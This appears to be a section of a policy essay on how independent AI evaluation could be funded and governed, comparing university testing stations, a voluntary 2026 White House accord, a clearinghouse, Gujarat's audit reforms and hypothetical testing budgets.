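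One precedent for publicly funded testing is the agricultural experiment station. In the nineteenth century, American farmers could not trust the labels on chemical fertiliser, so state legislatures paid universities to test it. The first permanent station was at Yale, and in 1887 Congress passed the Hatch Act to fund one in every state.

Robbins expects legislators to ask why the public should pay when AI companies already hire experts to grade their models' answers. She replies that those results are private and that the public would be buying comparisons and transparency. Her reply resembles Esposito and Zhang's public-goods argument for benchmarks.

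The stations would mostly test whether answers are true, so they would need little more than a customer's access. A developer could not easily keep them out, just as Volkswagen could not keep its cars from the West Virginia engineers. But the stations would struggle to study what a model does inside the company before the model is released.

Robbins also points out that academics across the country already work for AI companies. The stations would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules like those for housing testers, or a company's own paid advisers could end up evaluating its model.

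### The White House accord

The main American initiative so far leaves companies to choose and pay their own evaluators. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

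The companies agreed that by December 31 each would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

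Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments she lists covers whether anyone outside a company sees the results or how the company picks its auditor, so Anthropic could presumably choose Accenture.

In these respects the accord requires less than Gujarat's old system, in which the law required an audit and the regulator received the report. The accord is faster, since companies have only three months from signing to hire an auditor, while Congress would probably need much longer to set up a compulsory fund. But Kalkar and colleagues worry that official support for self-regulation will devalue independent verification, and the Gujarat results are a good reason to share that worry.

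| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before 2015 | The factory | The factory | Yes |
| Gujarat trial | A pool raised by the researchers | The researchers, at random | Yes |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The factory, at a fixed price | Software, at random | Yes |
| AI clearinghouse | Developers who opt in | The clearinghouse | No |
| Verification organisations | Companies, through a fund | The fund administrator | Yes, for high-risk uses |
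| University testing stations | Taxpayers | The universities | Developers need not agree |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No |

### One year's budget

A hypothetical budget shows how the source of funding affects a tester. Suppose a university group plans ten tests in a year. It spends $1.2 million on staff and $300,000 on secure offices, lawyers and insurance. Each test costs another $50,000 for computing and expert graders, which brings the total to $2 million.

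The group must pay three quarters of its costs even if it tests nothing, so losing a quarter of its income would stop all ten tests.

| Source of the $2 million | A bad year | Income left | Tests the group can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government appropriation | Congress cuts the budget by 15% | $1.7 million | 4 |
| Opt-in fees of $200,000 from each of ten developers | Two developers leave after critical reports | $1.6 million | 2 |
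| Philanthropy, half of it from one foundation | That foundation changes its priorities | $1 million | None, and it must lay off staff |

Public funding makes a testing group independent of developers but leaves it exposed to politicians and budget deadlines, as the cuts to housing test grants showed. The government may also be a customer for the system being tested, as the Home Office was for face recognition.

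If developers fund a testing group through fees they can stop paying, every critical report puts the group's future income at risk, even when a neutral body assigned the tester. If the law makes developers pay, the group doesn't lose income by publishing a critical report, although the companies can still lobby to reduce the fee.

A foundation has no financial stake in the results unless its endowment includes shares in AI companies, but it can decide which subjects receive attention. A foundation that worries mainly about catastrophic risks may pay for tests of deception and not for tests of hiring software, and the evaluators it funds will probably plan their work accordingly.

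A mixture of funding sources is safer. Suppose a testing group receives $800,000 a year from the government, $800,000 from compulsory fees and $400,000 from foundations, and has a reserve of $500,000. It could lose either of the larger sources and still run four tests that year. But it would have to replace the money before the next year began, because the reserve would be gone.

### Too few evaluators to assign

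Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified people to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. If only three groups can test a frontier model for deception, and two of them have recently worked for its developer, only one independent group is left and the assignment can't be random.

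Evaluators and developers also often share friends and opinions about which risks matter. Having a neutral body assign evaluators does not help, since any evaluator it picks may have the same blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include both technical specialists and experts on the places where people use AI, such as schools. They also propose professional certificates for evaluators, but nobody has yet set the criteria or accredited a body to issue them.

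Both the clearinghouse and the compulsory fund would support new evaluators, and steady pay should attract more of them, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. Training them will still take years. A scheme could begin with tests that more people can already run, such as bias tests of hiring software, and leave the hardest tests of frontier models to the few specialists who can run them now.

### Capture and political pressure

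A clearinghouse concentrates power because it accredits, pays and assigns every auditor. A company that influenced it could corrupt every audit, rather than only its own.

Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this by separating decisions about who qualifies from decisions about who gets the work, and by keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. But they place the fund administrator inside the oversight body, which weakens that separation. Their bidding process also leaves more room for favouritism than Gujarat's software does. They have a good reason to use bidding, since a random draw might assign a cybersecurity specialist to evaluate an AI classroom tutor. A reasonable compromise would be to decide first which evaluators are competent to do a test and then choose among them by lottery.

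All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for evaluation. Evaluators can lobby for rules that suit them, just as developers can, but the authors' interest does not make the design wrong.

Politicians can capture a clearinghouse too. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. That would keep officials out of the tests, but an administration that controlled the clearinghouse could still accredit auditors it favored or assign a harsh one to a company it disliked.

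Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the oversight body from political shifts and government salary caps, and note that it could be a non-profit. ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, is one example. A non-profit would still need a law to make companies pay. Robbins's stations would spread the work across many universities, which are harder to pressure all at once. But if a single federal programme funded them all, Congress could cut their money in one vote.

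### Who would opt in

Voluntary fees are the weakest part of the clearinghouse plan because, as with the EU's testing facilities, the developers who most need checking would probably be the least likely to join.

Some states have begun to offer incentives or set requirements, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Connecticut's pilot programme, enacted in May 2026, will let companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. A California law passed in September lets evaluators earn official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers from 2028 to have a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by financially independent auditors.

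The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. With such a requirement, a clearinghouse would only need to stop companies from choosing their auditors, since it would no longer have to persuade them to be audited.

### The cost to small developers

A compulsory fee could hurt small companies and protect large ones from competition. In the invented budget, a flat fee of $200,000 would be 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million and 0.001% for a company that earns $20 billion.

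With a sliding scale, the two largest of the ten developers might pay $700,000 each, three medium-sized ones $180,000 each and five small ones $12,000 each. This raises the same $2 million, and the start-up pays 0.6% of its revenue, but the two largest companies provide 70% of the money. If the scheme were voluntary, either could end all testing by leaving, because the remaining $1.3 million would not cover the group's staff and offices. It would therefore be hard to make a voluntary scheme both cheap for small developers and independent of large ones.

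The law can also exempt products that pose little risk. Kalkar and colleagues would base the requirement on how people use a system, so that a model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A start-up that sells hiring software would still have to pay for verification, and it should, because a rejected applicant loses the same job whether a small or a large company made the software.
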